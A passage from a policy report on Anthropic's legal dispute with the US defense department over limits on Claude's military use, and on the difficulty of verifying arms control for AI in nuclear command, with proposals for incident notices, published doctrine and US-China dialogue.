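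Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. It also said AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

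The department did not want any supplier to hold a veto over lawful operations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael noted that Anthropic could change Claude's guardrails and its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. He added that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and said this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute similarly argues that a vital supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche,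 the acting attorney general, as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

A commander cannot plan an operation around software that might refuse a task halfway through, but a manufacturer that thinks its product will fail at a task has good reason to say so. Even if the department had accepted the restriction, it would have been weak because it existed only in the contract. According to the court, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

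### The terms other developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. News outlets reported in February that Elon Musk's company xAI had accepted all lawful uses for classified work. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Anthropic's deadline. The contract language it published allows use for all lawful purposes and bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said it would run the models only in the cloud, with its own safeguards and with security-cleared staff involved.

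OpenAI's version of the contract gave the department what it wanted on the main issue, because the limit depends on the government's own rules. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every attack, and the defense secretary can change it. OpenAI's technical safeguards might restrict more than the contract does, but outsiders cannot test them on classified systems.

China criticised the American demand for unrestricted use. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that a Chinese defence spokesperson, when asked about the demand, said all relevant weapon systems must stay under human control to avoid "technological runaway". China has not published the terms on which its own companies supply its military.

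### Where the case stands

Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that it had to sue in two courts because the department had used two different statutes. On 27 August the California court ruled in Anthropic's favour. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had no evidence that the company would sabotage its models. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can read. However, the court accepted that the department may choose whichever supplier it likes.

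The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a 2018 law that defines a supply-chain risk more broadly. The majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch". The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at covert sabotage, not at a company that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

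The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has overturned rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

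However the case ends, contract terms are a weak way to keep AI out of weapons when a government can turn to a competitor. The demand for "all lawful uses" also makes the law more important. If Congress turned the principle in section 1638 into a prohibition, letting AI launch nuclear weapons would no longer be a lawful use, and the standard contract clause would exclude it for every supplier.

### Why inspectors would struggle

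Earlier arms control relied on things inspectors could measure. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside but carried different sets of warheads, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off.

Inspectors have no such instrument for software. If they examine a warning computer on Monday and find no AI on it, technicians could install an AI system on Tuesday and delete it before the next visit. Inspectors could ask for a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file, and use it to confirm that the computer holds the approved program. But the hash would not reveal a second computer in another building or show whether the officers who receive the program's advice ever reject it.

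The need for secrecy makes checking even harder. A state that showed inspectors exactly where people check a warning would also show an enemy which people and cables to attack. An inspector who learned enough about the warning software to judge its reliability might learn how to fool it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* concludes that international limits are unlikely because verification would remain daunting "even with highly intrusive inspections". This is a convincing objection to a treaty that keeps AI out of nuclear command entirely, but a much weaker one to safeguards that a state adopts for its own sake. A country with a separate warning channel is less likely to start a war by mistake, whether or not its rival has one. The paper also accepts that states can reduce the risks of their own AI, and that AI could in some settings strengthen human control.

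Even an unverifiable promise carries some risk for a state that breaks it. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a defector, an intercepted message or a leaked budget exposes a secret system for automated launch. The chance of exposure within 20 years is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

That might discourage a government that cares about its reputation. It would do less to discourage one that expects an attack next month.

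### What rivals could still exchange

States can give each other useful information without opening their command systems to inspection. The easiest step is to publish doctrine that states which actions need a person, how many people they need, and what those people must be able to see. A government could lie, but it would also have to train its own officers, and officers who learned the published rule would notice an order to ignore it.

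Kimball wants militaries to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and to accept independent audits. Auditors with security clearance could answer to a parliament and publish only a summary. A rival would have little reason to trust the summary, so the audits would mainly benefit the country being audited, where they could uncover a shortcut that commanders did not know about.

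In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar agreement could cover AI failures. The European Leadership Network suggests dedicated procedures for such incidents, regular hotline tests, and advance notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems. Its model is the Vienna Document, under which European states, the United States and Canada exchange military information and announce large exercises.

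Rivals have worked together on a software problem in nuclear warning systems. In the last days of 1999, Russian and American officers sat together in Colorado and watched US warning data, in case the millennium bug produced a false alarm. The arrangement lasted only a few weeks. In 2000 the two governments agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow for sharing such data, but it never opened.

Engineers could also agree on test standards without revealing test results. The standards might require that warning software be tested against false tracks, missing sensors and leaked exercise data before anyone relies on it. A rival would learn that the other side knows what to test for, though not whether its system passed. Officers could go a little further by showing foreign visitors, at a retired launch centre, that a launch takes two people and a code. This would prove that the procedure exists,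 but not that the state has no other way to launch.

The first step for the United States and China is to agree on vocabulary. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together experts from both countries for unofficial talks on AI and national security. Each team wrote a glossary so the other would know exactly what it meant by each term. Brookings's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) has grown slowly, with nine terms added in March 2025 and one in January 2026.

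CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, urged Trump in May to hand the subject of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts. That month, he and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The agreement concerns AI in general, so nuclear command would be only one of several possible topics. Incident notices would be a sensible first item because they require little trust. If faulty software sent a government's bomber crews to their aircraft, that government would have good reason to tell its rival it was a mistake.
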